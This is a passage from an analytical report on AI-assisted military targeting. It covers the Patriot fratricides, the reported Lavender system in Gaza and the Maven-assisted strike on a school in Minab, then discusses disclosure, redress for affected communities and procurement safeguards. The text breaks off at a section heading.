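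On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet after the system's software reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a commander ordered the launchers made ready in case the crew needed them. In his account, the system was in automatic mode, so the missiles launched as soon as the launchers were ready, without anyone approving the shot.

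The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. It counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. The two mistaken shootdowns amounted to about one in 20,000 flights, but 18% of the Patriot's eleven engagements. To be reasonably sure before a war that the error rate was below one in 20,000 flights, testers would need about 60,000 friendly flights without a mistake. No trial is that large, so crews have to expect errors that testing didn't reveal. The panel recommended more operator involvement and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

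John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the Army Research Laboratory, explains them in *Patriot Wars* (2017) as a human-factors problem. The Army had automated a great deal without working out what job this left for the crew. Crews had to watch a system that was nearly always right and intervene when it was wrong, which people do badly. Hawley writes that testers had seen the Patriot misclassify objects years before the war, but the Army had neither fixed the problem nor prepared crews for it. Crews trained largely through drills, which are poor preparation for unusual cases.

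This case has the best evidence of the three, because official investigators could question the crews and examine the equipment. But it does not show that crews should always approve each shot by hand. Ballistic missiles may leave too little time for that, and a crew that doubted every warning would eventually let a real missile through.

### Targeting software in Gaza

Much less is certain about Israel's use of software to find targets in Gaza. The Israeli military acknowledged one system, Habsora ("the Gospel"), in November 2023. It said the system made recommendations to analysts, and that the goal was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the identification made by a person. This is a strange goal for a safeguard, because analysts could also meet it by approving every recommendation.

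The most serious claims concern a second system. In *Lavender*, published by +972 Magazine in April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham quoted six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described software that scored most of Gaza's residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The Israeli military responded in statements to +972 and *The Guardian*.

| Subject | What the officers said | What the military replied |
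|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Lavender picked out suspected militants | It is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and the military uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts who is one |
| Numbers | It flagged up to 37,000 people | It is not a list of operatives eligible for attack |
| Review | Often about 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the target was a man | Analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal definition and other restrictions |
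| Errors | About 10% of those flagged, based on a sample | The reply gave no error rate |
| Civilians | Early in the war, up to 15 or 20 could die for one junior militant | Forces assess each strike individually and do not attack if the expected harm is excessive |

If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on the list. Reviewing everyone would take 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or 3,700 hours at six minutes each. But the longer review would achieve little if the officer still checked only the target's sex, because that check catches a mistake only when the person flagged is a woman. Abraham's sources said the people wrongly flagged included men who shared a name with a militant or had been given a militant's old phone. One source added that the developers had trained the software partly on data about civil defence workers, which could teach it to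 flag people who resembled them.

Abraham also described a tool that alerted officers when a listed man entered his home. The bomb sometimes fell hours later, when the man might have left but his family was still there. An officer could therefore have been right about the man when the alert arrived and still have approved an attack that killed only his relatives.

Six officers described similar practices, which is significant evidence, and other reporting supports part of what they said. In December 2024 *The New York Times* reported an order that let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike, and the military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack of October 2023. But no test report, review log or list of targets is public, and each officer saw only part of the operation. Later accounts have also exaggerated the claims. For example, Responsible Statecraft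 cites the magazine for approvals that took "a few seconds", but the source had said 20 seconds.

The two accounts may contradict each other less than they appear to, because the military described what its rules require of analysts and the officers described what analysts did. Records of what each analyst opened, and for how long, could show whether analysts followed the rules.

### The Iran campaign and the school in Minab

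On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, two cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are higher, including at least 175 in Turse's *Pentagon Report* (2026).

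The school had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) naval base, which was still less than 100 yards away. A wall went up between them sometime from 2013 to 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times. The school also had its own website. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the school's separate entrances to 2015 or 2016 and found a play area on Google Earth from 2017. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the change and flagged it. The note went unseen because the military's systems were not connected, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites a Los Angeles Times report. The targeting staff's records therefore still listed the site as a military facility.

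The main tool in the war on Iran was the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines data from many sources and helps staff plan strikes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, Maven identified priority targets and helped choose weapons for them. Accounts differ on the role of the language models connected to it. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude, working within Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. American officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

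In March, the same officials thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed an ordinary human mistake. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached a similar conclusion from its own sources. Bloomberg's investigation in September complicated this account. According to EconoTimes, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review said that Maven had recommended the school's site as a target, and that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had trusted Maven's recommendations too much.

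These accounts are compatible. On the reported evidence, the error came from people who had recorded the site as military years earlier, not from the software mistaking a school for a naval building. Maven's list of recommended targets repeated that error. Nobody has shown that the strike depended on Maven, because officers working by hand from the same record might have chosen the site too. Automation could still have made the strike more likely by making it possible to hit more sites on the first day, but that is a guess.

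No public source shows what reviewers saw on screen or how long anyone spent on the school. According to Semafor, reviewers who did not compare new satellite pictures with old ones would have had little reason to doubt the record. The overall pace is better known. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that US forces selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what they could process before Maven. It also quotes a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's AI chief that US forces used over 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets in 96 hours, partly with the help of xAI's chatbot Grok.

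That is an average of one target every three minutes, but each review could have taken longer because many people worked in parallel. At six minutes each, checking the 1,000 first-day targets would take 100 hours, or one shift for 13 analysts, which a large headquarters could staff. Comparing old and new images might take an hour per site, which would require 125 analysts for a shift. More time would have protected the school only if reviewers had used it to look beyond the record.

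Bloomberg's sources said that specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. Just Security also mentions reports that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. If the reports are true, at least one safeguard worked and people with authority ignored it, which would be a failure of command more than of software.

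**The state of the investigations.** Turse reported a preliminary American finding, made in March, that a US "targeting error" had caused the strike. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026), a CNN article in Egypt Independent, reports that an officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the full report in April, but the command held on to it. Three sources told CNN that by July leaders had still not ordered the standard review of the intelligence behind the strike. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late October, so the most detailed account of Maven's part comes from unnamed sources in news reports.

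The UN mission, which reported on 17 September, rejected the possibility that the missiles had been meant for the neighbouring base and hit the school by accident, writes Anzalone (2026) in *UN Report*. This fits the reports of an outdated record, since a force can aim precisely at a building and be wrong about what it is. The legal conclusion is more contentious. According to EconoTimes, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by directing an attack at a civilian building. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case. A breach of the duty to take precautions is easier to argue from what is known. Human Rights Watch, in *Iran* (2026), treats the use of outdated intelligence as evidence that US forces had not taken all feasible precautions.

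On 16 September, the day before the UN mission reported, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. They apparently spoke before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body. Its *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. The hearing's record includes Abraham's article on Lavender. The commission listed nobody from the Pentagon or its inquiry, so the hearing is better evidence of what outside experts fear than of how the school came to be on the target list.

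Since the strike, Central Command has tightened its procedures and made more use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This is a sensible use of AI because software can compare thousands of old and new pictures, which tired people would find tedious, and alert an analyst to a new wall or playground. But the check has to draw on sources other than the targeting database, or it will confirm the database's errors.

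### When a person or a machine prevented harm

The best-known case of a person correctly overriding a military warning system is from September 1983. A Soviet early-warning system reported five American nuclear missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had detected nothing. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Unlike the Patriot crew, Petrov had a second source of information and an independent idea of what an attack should look like.

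Software has prevented harm too. Since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with a system that takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and credits it with saving more than ten pilots. In some cases the pilot had passed out and could not have approved anything. The Air Force can count these rescues because the aircraft records its height, its course and the moment the system took over. The combat system on the *Vincennes* could also have prevented harm if the crew had believed it. It correctly showed the airliner climbing, but they thought the airliner was descending towards them.

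Such cases are much harder to find for targeting software. When an analyst rejects a recommendation to bomb a building, no one opens an inquiry, and the force has no reason to find out who was inside, so nobody may learn whether she was right. If she was, publishing the case could reveal what the force watches and how the software fails. The records may not exist either. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*, the US defence department was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024 and replied that it could not determine whether AI had been used. If a force cannot tell which strikes involved AI, it probably cannot count the bad recommendations its analysts stopped.

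This gap also affects the case for the technology. Task & Purpose reports that Joseph Votel, a retired general, favours AI in target selection because it can search huge amounts of data much faster than people can. A faster search could well find a school that people would miss. Supporters and critics would both benefit from a log of every recommendation that a person rejected, with the reason for the rejection and any later evidence about the site.

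### What a design requirement could have prevented

The table sorts the failures by type. The entries for Gaza and Minab depend on accounts that the governments concerned have denied or not confirmed.

| Case | What failed | Requirement that might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Data (criteria too broad), training, missing communications | Criteria matched to the enemy's actual weapons, and drills with false alarms |
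| Hornet, 2003 | Interface and the choice of mode | A separate, deliberate action before the system can fire automatically |
| Gaza, if the officers are right | Policy above all, with weak data and a very short review | A logged check against a source other than the software |
| Minab, if the reports are right | Data, staffing and perhaps too much trust in the software | The date of the last check on every record, and any conflicting notes beside it |

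The Hornet case is the clearest example of a failure that better design could have prevented. If readying the launchers and permitting automatic fire had been separate actions, the commander could have prepared for an attack without causing the launchers to fire. The change would cost little and would not depend on anyone staying alert.

Minab is nearly as clear a case, if the reported cause is right. The play area was visible by 2017, so the record was at least nine years out of date. Suppose 400 of 1,000 sites lacked a recent check and each needed an hour's work. A staff of 50 could check them all in one eight-hour shift. The attackers chose the day the campaign began, so they could have done this beforehand. The software should hold back any site without a recent check until an analyst has looked at recent pictures, with a named commander able to make exceptions. A warning alone would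 be weaker, because staff who saw it on 400 sites would soon learn to click past it.

A design requirement would have the least effect in Gaza. If commanders had decided to accept a 10% error rate and a 20-second review, they could also have switched off a feature that enforced a longer review. Logs would make such a decision easier to prove later, but only to people allowed to read them.

These cases also blur the distinction between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it, which David Deptula, a retired US general, calls critical. By every account Maven only supported the decision to strike in Minab, but a wrong record still passed through it to a strike. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) warns that tests of AI models reveal little about how people use them under time pressure and in a military hierarchy. In early trials Maven recognised tanks 60% of the time, compared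 with 84% for human analysts, but even perfect recognition would not have corrected the school's label.

A bill before Congress from Senator Slotkin would require AI systems used in attacks to make no more errors than trained people. Maven could pass that test and still recommend the school as a target, because people working from the same outdated record would make the same mistake. Senator Schiff's bill would require tests in realistic conditions with civilians present. It would be the better safeguard, provided the tests included buildings whose use had changed since the database was last updated.

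## Can affected communities be informed and heard when systems are secret?

People who live near a target sometimes know things that analysts do not. Any parent in Minab could have told US Central Command that the site it listed as a military facility was a school. But the parents did not know about the list and had nowhere to send a correction. The secrecy that stops opponents from evading or deceiving a system also prevents people who could point out its mistakes from doing so.

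### What to disclose, and to whom

A government could disclose at least seven kinds of information about a system, and some are much riskier to disclose than others. Travellers can see that a checkpoint photographs faces, so an opponent learns almost nothing if the army admits it. If the army published the watch-list, however, wanted people would know to stay away. The table suggests what each audience could reasonably receive.

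| Information | Public | Affected communities | Parliament | Courts | Cleared inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Yes, unless the system depends on surprise | Yes, in local languages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Purpose | In general terms | Also where to complain | In full, in closed session | In full | In full |
| Rules for use | Safeguards, but not what triggers an alert | Also how to pass a checkpoint safely | In full, in closed session | Those that bear on the case | In full |
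| Test results | Overall results and where the tests took place | Also results for local groups | Detailed summary | Those that bear on the case | Raw data |
| Error rates | Averages | Also rates for local groups | Rates by group and condition | Those that bear on the case | Current figures from the field |
| Incidents | Serious harm, if necessary after a delay | The same, with families told first | All serious incidents, promptly | The whole file | Near misses too |
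| Individual decisions | Totals only | A decision about oneself, unless it would warn a suspect | Serious cases | The whole file | Any file on request |

An army must assume that whatever it tells a community also reaches the enemy. The second and third columns therefore differ mainly in language, local detail and timing. If the army publishes a safeguard, such as a rule that guards must check a traveller's papers before detaining her, she can recognise a breach and an opponent gains little. Publishing the triggers is harder to justify, although it would let migrant workers explain why they all use prepaid phones.

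An army needs to take particular care over which error rates it publishes. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100,000 people pass through a set of checkpoints in a month and ten of them are on the watch-list. The software catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others, or about 100 people. From these averages, guards, courts and travellers would learn that about 92% of alerts are wrong. An opponent would learn that one listed person in ten gets through, but not how. Inspectors also need to know if the software misses most faces lit from one side, but the public does not, and publishing that weakness would show opponents how to evade detection.

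Officially admitting a mistaken strike reveals little to the opponent, who usually knows where the missile landed. Explaining the cause may be more sensitive. If the software misread a certain kind of roof, an opponent could exploit the fault until somebody fixed it. This justifies delaying the explanation, but not withholding it permanently. Closed sessions of parliament reduce the risk of leaks, but they stop members from checking what they hear with outside experts.

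### What governments publish

Canada's published assessments are the most useful civilian model. Before a federal department automates decisions about people, it answers a questionnaire about the system, its data and its likely effects. The answers determine an impact level from I to IV, which sets the safeguards, and the department publishes the result. Anyone can read the assessment of software that sorts visa applications, for example. But Canada and other governments treat defence and intelligence differently.

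| Place | Public record | Defence and intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Departments may withhold information on national security grounds, and freedom-of-information law does not cover MI5, MI6 or GCHQ |
| Canada | Algorithmic impact assessments | The directive, as Canada first issued it in 2019, excluded national security systems |
| US | Yearly inventories of AI uses | The defence department and the intelligence agencies are exempt |
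| EU | Database under the AI Act | The act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and police and border systems go into a section closed to the public |

The American exemption is too broad, because it covers a whole department. An opponent would gain nothing from learning that the Pentagon uses AI to sort job applications. The Department of Homeland Security publishes an inventory of its AI uses, including face matching at airports and borders, and this has not made the technology useless. Exempting particular facts would protect security better than exempting whole organisations, because officials would have to say what harm each disclosure could do.

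JSP 936, the British directive, is more open in principle. In it the UK Ministry of Defence accepts that defence must be seen to be ethical and should disclose as much as security allows. The directive includes civilians among the groups that may need to understand a system, and it requires "clearly signposted avenues for redress" where AI may affect people's well-being. But the public version replaces the name of the policy that sets out those avenues with the words "extant internal policy", so civilians can learn from it that the avenues exist but not which policy describes them.

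Campaigners have tried to provide the missing information. In September 2026 Drone Wars UK, which published *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, released what it believes is the first list of British military AI programmes, with 26 entries. The Ministry of Defence refused to give details of three of them, the air force's Deep Thought, Omnia and Organon.

### The British ethics panel

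The UK Ministry of Defence set up an AI Ethics Advisory Panel in 2021, with members from defence, universities, industry and civil society. The panel could challenge policies but not decide anything, according to the ministry's official page, *Ministry of Defence AI Ethics Advisory Panel*. It let a few outsiders see plans that the public could not.

At first the public could not see the panel's work either. In August 2023 Drone Wars UK (2023) released papers it had obtained through a freedom-of-information request. Independent members had repeatedly asked for openness, but the ministry was refusing to publish the minutes. Less than a month later, officials told the panel they wanted to publish them (UK Ministry of Defence, *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes*, 2023). By May 2024, according to the ministry's minutes, publication had become routine. Officials also planned to compile and publish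 members' conflicts of interest, which is sensible because one member works for the arms manufacturer BAE Systems.

In the April 2023 minutes of its AI ethics panel, the UK Ministry of Defence blanked out whole passages, including what seems to be the title of a draft policy. The ministry's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) is much more informative. Members wanted operators to have ways to disagree with a machine, and suggested that forces record each time AI informed one of the smaller decisions leading up to a strike. Without such a record, the United States could not determine whether it had used AI in its 2024 strikes in Iraq, even though a senior official had boasted of it, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*.

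That panel meeting, in December 2025, was the first since February, and members asked to meet more often. According to Drone Wars UK, the ministry had replaced the panel with an "AI Expert Advisory Group" by September 2026. In August, the official page still described the old panel as active.

The panel never gave affected people abroad a way to be heard. Its *Terms of Reference* refer to reflecting "the values of our citizens", and its attendance lists consist of academics, engineers, officials and a few campaigners. International bodies have a similar gap. GC REAIM calls for inclusive dialogue and thanks ministries from six countries, the Red Cross and several research bodies for comments on its draft, but it names no organisation from a community that military AI has harmed.

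### Challenging a result that nobody mentions

The problem also arises outside war. In 2005 police handcuffed Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, when she tried to board a flight in San Francisco. An FBI agent had put her on the No Fly List by ticking the wrong boxes on a form. She sued in 2006, but the mistake came to light only in 2013. Software trained on the list would have treated her entry as correct.

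American citizens and permanent residents now have a somewhat better chance. After a court ruled in 2014 that the procedure was unfair, the government agreed to tell those it had stopped from flying whether they were on the list, and sometimes to summarise the reasons. Foreign travellers can ask for a review, but the government will neither confirm nor deny that they are listed. Travellers whom guards search at every airport but allow to fly may never learn whether the cause is a list, software or chance.

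In Britain, people who suspect that an intelligence agency has spied on them can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal without proof. The tribunal can see secret files. If it finds nothing unlawful, it tells the complainant only that it has made no determination in their favour, so they cannot tell whether the agency watched them lawfully or not at all. A separate commissioner inspects the agencies and must tell a person about a serious error that has harmed them, if disclosure is in the public interest. This duty is valuable because it does not depend on the victim's suspicions, but it works only if somebody recognises the error.

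When a case reaches court, Britain and Canada sometimes use special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see secret evidence and argue on the person's behalf. After seeing the evidence, they generally need permission to discuss it with the person. Suppose software flagged a man because his phone was tracked to a militant's house. The advocate can question whether the location data is accurate, but only the man knows that he had sold the phone a week earlier. In 2009 Britain's highest court ruled that the government must tell people under control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects' movements, enough about the case against them to instruct their advocates. The government does not owe the same to everyone a system flags.

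In 2022, the EU's highest court ruled on the use of software that screens air passengers for terrorism and serious crime. Authorities need not reveal the screening criteria while they handle a passenger's complaint, but they must help her understand how the criteria work so that she can decide whether to go to court. The court also ruled out self-learning systems that change the criteria without human involvement, partly because nobody might be able to explain why such a system flagged a passenger. The ruling shows that a government can explain how a screening system works without revealing its criteria, although this does little for passengers who don't know that the software flagged them.

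### Reporting harm in a war

In a conflict, an armed force usually starts reviewing a death when a relative, a journalist or a casualty-recording group reports it. The force compares the place and time with those of its own strikes and decides whether it was probably responsible. If so, it may acknowledge the death, pay the family and change its procedures.

The United States strengthened this process in 2022, after press reports of botched strikes in Afghanistan and Syria. Just Security describes a four-year plan of more than 100 actions, which placed civilian harm specialists at the commands and created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence.

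Much of this has since been cut. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that the defence secretary asked top commanders about cutting the programme, then overrode their advice to keep it. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence (2026) had about 40 staff in January 2025 and has since lost about two-thirds of them. The DoD Inspector General (2026) published an evaluation of the plan in May 2026. According to Stars and Stripes (2026), it found that officials had in effect been shutting down parts of a programme that Congress requires, and so may have broken federal law. According to Defense One, the backlash may lead to a partial restoration.

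The Pentagon also stopped funding a database that tracked civilian harm, according to The Intercept (2026). On the day the evaluation came out, the commander of the Iran campaign said that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The database could have helped to corroborate them. The centre's former head of harm assessments nevertheless called the evaluation a "whitewash" that played down the damage.

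The process still leads the military to admit some civilian harm. *US strikes targeting Houthis killed 153 civilians in Yemen last year* (Finley, 2026) describes a Pentagon review of three strikes in April 2025. The worst, on the port of Ras Isa, killed 80 civilians and injured 171. The review reached Congress and the press about 16 months after the strikes. *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn, 2026) calls the strikes the largest incidents the military has admitted in years, but adds that the military has not accounted for dozens of other victims from 2025.

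Families in Minab have received less. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school. More than 120 days later, the government had not directly accepted blame. Airwars (2026), which keeps a detailed public record of the strike, notes that as of June the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base. Airwars records elsewhere that the head of Central Command has also denied that American munitions were involved in 38 other cases of damage to Iranian schools and health facilities. He may be right, since a command can check where its own weapons went, but nobody outside can test the denial.

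The Pentagon has made few condolence payments, although a 2019 law allowed it to spend up to $3 million a year on them. These payments are not an admission of legal fault.

Communities can also be heard before an attack without learning any secrets. Humanitarian organisations often give warring parties the coordinates of hospitals, schools and shelters so that planners can keep them off target lists. The people who report a site don't need to know whether it was on a target list. A trusted intermediary could have passed on the location of the Minab school this way. But an army could misuse the coordinates. In Syria, hospitals came under attack after the UN shared their locations with the warring parties.

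### Have complaints changed any systems?

The clearest changes to a military system came after the Minab strike. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by The Yeshiva World. The software can now help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian or military use, and the military has added more public sources to its targeting process. The school's website would be one such source. However, Maven still cannot correct the official databases it relies on, so the wrong label could remain in them.

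This is evidence that publicised harm can lead to a redesign, but it doesn't show that complaints can. The changes came after the deaths of more than a hundred children, months of press investigations and questions from Congress. No report through a military's own civilian-harm process is publicly known to have changed an AI system.

Outside war, legal challenges have succeeded once people knew what to challenge. In August 2020, the British Home Office dropped a tool that rated visa applicants red, amber or green partly by nationality, after a migrants' rights charity had begun legal action. That same month, the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police, which had scanned faces in public places from marked vans. The force had not properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex, and it later commissioned independent tests. Ed Bridges could bring the case because the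 police had announced that they were using the cameras.

### Would disclosure to cleared overseers be enough?

Many officials think affected communities can be informed and heard even when systems are secret. An inspector with clearance can read the raw logs, compare thousands of decisions and demand corrections without revealing anything to an opponent. The Minab case partly supports this view. An American analyst had flagged the school in 2019, so an inspector who could search both databases might have found the error without asking anyone in Iran.

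Critics reply that people cannot accept or contest what they do not know about. Inspectors would not know that a man had sold his phone, and may lose their posts if they become inconvenient. In January 2025 President Trump removed three members of the board that oversees the privacy effects of American counterterrorism, leaving it without a quorum. The cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff and the replacement of the British panel also show how easily a government can weaken its own critics. Elected overseers may not know what to ask about. More than 120 House Democrats had to write to the Pentagon in March 2026 to ask whether Maven had identified the school as a target, according to Air Force Times.

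Brian Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) calls for a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, so few commanders would agree to switch it off in the middle of a campaign. They might accept a narrower pause, for instance one covering only fixed sites that nobody had recently checked, until an auditor found the cause of the harm.

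Better evidence could settle part of the dispute. Researchers with access could sample confirmed errors in watch-lists and target databases, and record who noticed each one first and whether an inspector had already seen the file. If inspectors found nearly all of them, the case for wider disclosure would be weaker. An armed force could also run a trial on its own territory, deliberately mislabelling some buildings and comparing the number of errors corrected by security-cleared inspectors with the number corrected by local residents. To test whether publishing information would make its systems easier to evade, it could compare how often they caught test teams before and after the teams read what it proposed to publish.

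Shabibi (2026) found in *Maven's dawn* that civilian harm in Somalia increased when the United States introduced AI into targeting there, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. But the United States also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017. Without a public record of which strikes used AI, nobody outside the military can separate the effect of AI from the effect of the looser rules.

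No trial could settle the whole dispute, because some critics object to secrecy even where it causes no errors. They think a government owes people an explanation when it watches them or puts them in danger, even if the explanation wouldn't improve the system. These critics would still object if inspectors caught every wrong face match at a checkpoint, because travellers would have no say in whether the checkpoint should scan their faces.

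## Do the requirements survive purchase, updates and rapid deployment?

An inspector who finds a fault can get it corrected only if the armed force has the access, staff and legal right to change the software. These depend largely on the contract, which also affects whether a design requirement still has any effect years later. The earlier review-time example required analysts to reject at least 90% of a targeting tool's wrong nominations. That requirement can be lost in the tender, when the supplier uses a ready-made model, in the acceptance test, after retraining, when the force finds a new use for the tool, or when the tool leaves service.

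### From tender to acceptance

*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study for SIPRI (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), describes six phases of a typical military purchase. The buyer assesses its needs, specifies technical requirements, invites bids, selects a supplier, manages the contract and delivery, and reviews the result. Specifying the requirements is particularly important because safeguards left out at that stage are hard to add later. Competition also discourages bidders from adding safeguards that the specification omits. If a tender requires only 95% accuracy in recognising vehicles, a company that also works on helping analysts notice errors will have to charge more, and will probably lose the contract.

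The contract then settles what the supplier must deliver and prove. In JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence recommends considering long-term support in contracts, including access to and ownership of data, algorithms and models. This should be compulsory, because without access the ministry may be unable to find out why a retrained tool behaves differently. The American rules of September 2026 are firmer. According to ExecutiveGov, they require contracts to give the government enough rights to operate, maintain and modify its software over the long term.

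A general-purpose model poses a further difficulty because a company trained it before the ministry wrote any requirements. JSP 936 obliges suppliers who build on other companies' software to give "compelling arguments" that the result deserves confidence. But the supplier may know little about how the model was made, and The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* warns that suppliers may be reluctant to share everything they know. Powell and Oswald (2024) add that assurance can easily become rubber-stamping if the buyer does not examine the evidence closely.

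The acceptance test is the buyer's best chance to refuse a product, but it may measure the wrong thing. In November 2025 Britain launched a pilot of the AI Model Arena, which compares models against the ministry's benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. It went live in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*. The Arena gives the ministry evidence that does not come from the seller, but its benchmarks do not measure how well people use the model. A tool could therefore come first and still fail the requirement that analysts catch 90% of its errors.

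### The pressure to buy faster

Armed forces designed their purchasing rules for equipment such as the F-35 fighter, which the United States conceived in the mid-1990s and first received in 2011. The defence companies Palantir and Anduril told a British parliamentary committee that AI products take only weeks or months. Delay can leave users with worse tools. GovCIO Media's *Pentagon eyes AI agents to slash software approval times* quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as saying that approval to operate software can take two years, by which time a model may be out of date. He suggests using generative AI for much of the compliance paperwork. This would save time, but completed forms would be weaker evidence that anyone had thought about the risks.

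Goussac and Boulanin compare three attempts to deploy military technology faster. In Ukraine, military units can buy directly from an online catalogue of more than 1,000 products. This gives users unusual influence, since a unit that dislikes one drone can order another. But a unit at the front can hardly test for rare errors, and civilians near its targets have no part in the choice. The products reportedly pass a legal and ethical review, but little about that review is public.

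The American Replicator programme, announced in 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The Pentagon said its existing ethics policies would apply, but Goussac and Boulanin found it unclear how those policies would work at that speed. Britain's 2024 procurement model allows at most five years for equipment and three for digital programmes. It favours fielding a basic version early and then improving it, but does not explain how the ministry's commitments on responsible AI fit into this process.

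Goussac and Boulanin think speed and safeguards can be compatible if governments plan for both. Buyers should ask whether they need AI at all, keep an independent ability to test suppliers' claims, and make clear who is responsible for each purchasing decision. The study makes three recommendations:

- States should write their legal obligations and policy commitments on military AI into their procurement processes.
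- They should publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation and testing protocols.
- They should discuss procurement in international talks on military AI.

The second recommendation would help most, because a company can design a system to meet a published error rate but not a word such as "responsible". The study draws on public documents, a closed workshop and interviews, and Goussac and Boulanin found it hard to establish how states apply their commitments in practice. The study is therefore better evidence of where safeguards could fit than of whether they work. None of the recommendations mentions operators, so a government could follow all three without showing the tool to its analysts before delivery.

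### Who approves and who can stop a British project

JSP 936 requires an ethical risk assessment at the start of a project and again whenever a material change to its scope or outputs may alter the risk. The team rates the likelihood and impact of harm together, and the rating determines who must approve the project.

| Rating | Level of approval |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior officials, or exceptionally ministers |
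| Major | A body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the investment committee |
| Moderate or minor | The command or organisation responsible, which may delegate the decision |

AI used to deliver force merits "special attention", as do novel or contentious uses. The public cannot tell exactly what separates "moderate" from "major", because the assessment toolkit is in the directive's second part. *Supporting Resources*, a page of the training site made with Dstl, describes that part as not currently available to the public.

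Every major British defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Its board must send the second permanent secretary an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. When a system moves from developers to an operational command, the command's officer must understand and accept the risk. The officer must also be satisfied that any foreign-made AI meets British policy. These checks are compulsory, but organisations mostly carry them out themselves. Independent ethics checks are recommended but not required for large projects, projects with significant ethical risk, and teams that regularly produce AI.

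The directive also requires the force to take a system in use out of service if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. This rule is strong, but it does not specify who must act. An analyst who notices a fault needs to know whether she may switch the tool off herself. The force also needs a fallback, because a base under attack may be safer with a faulty defence against drones than with none. Someone also has to notice the fault. The directive requires monitoring "at an appropriate rate", which is hard to enforce without an agreed rate.

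The AI Practitioner's Handbook, which the ministry's Defence AI Centre published in 2026, suggests how to keep the evidence up to date. Whittaker explains in *AI and Defence* that a model card is a short document on a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations, which the team revises as the model changes. A system card covers the wider system and its surroundings, because a model card alone does not show how the risks depend on where and how people use the model. The handbook is guidance, but JSP 936 requires every model intended for real-world use to come with the information people need to judge its risks. The directive recommends, but does not require, that this information include known errors and weaknesses.

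For the targeting tool, the model card might record that the model often misidentifies vehicles at dusk. The system card should record the analysts' catch rate, the trial conditions and the version they used. Without the version number, people may keep quoting the 90% figure long after that model has been replaced.

### What the senior officers admit

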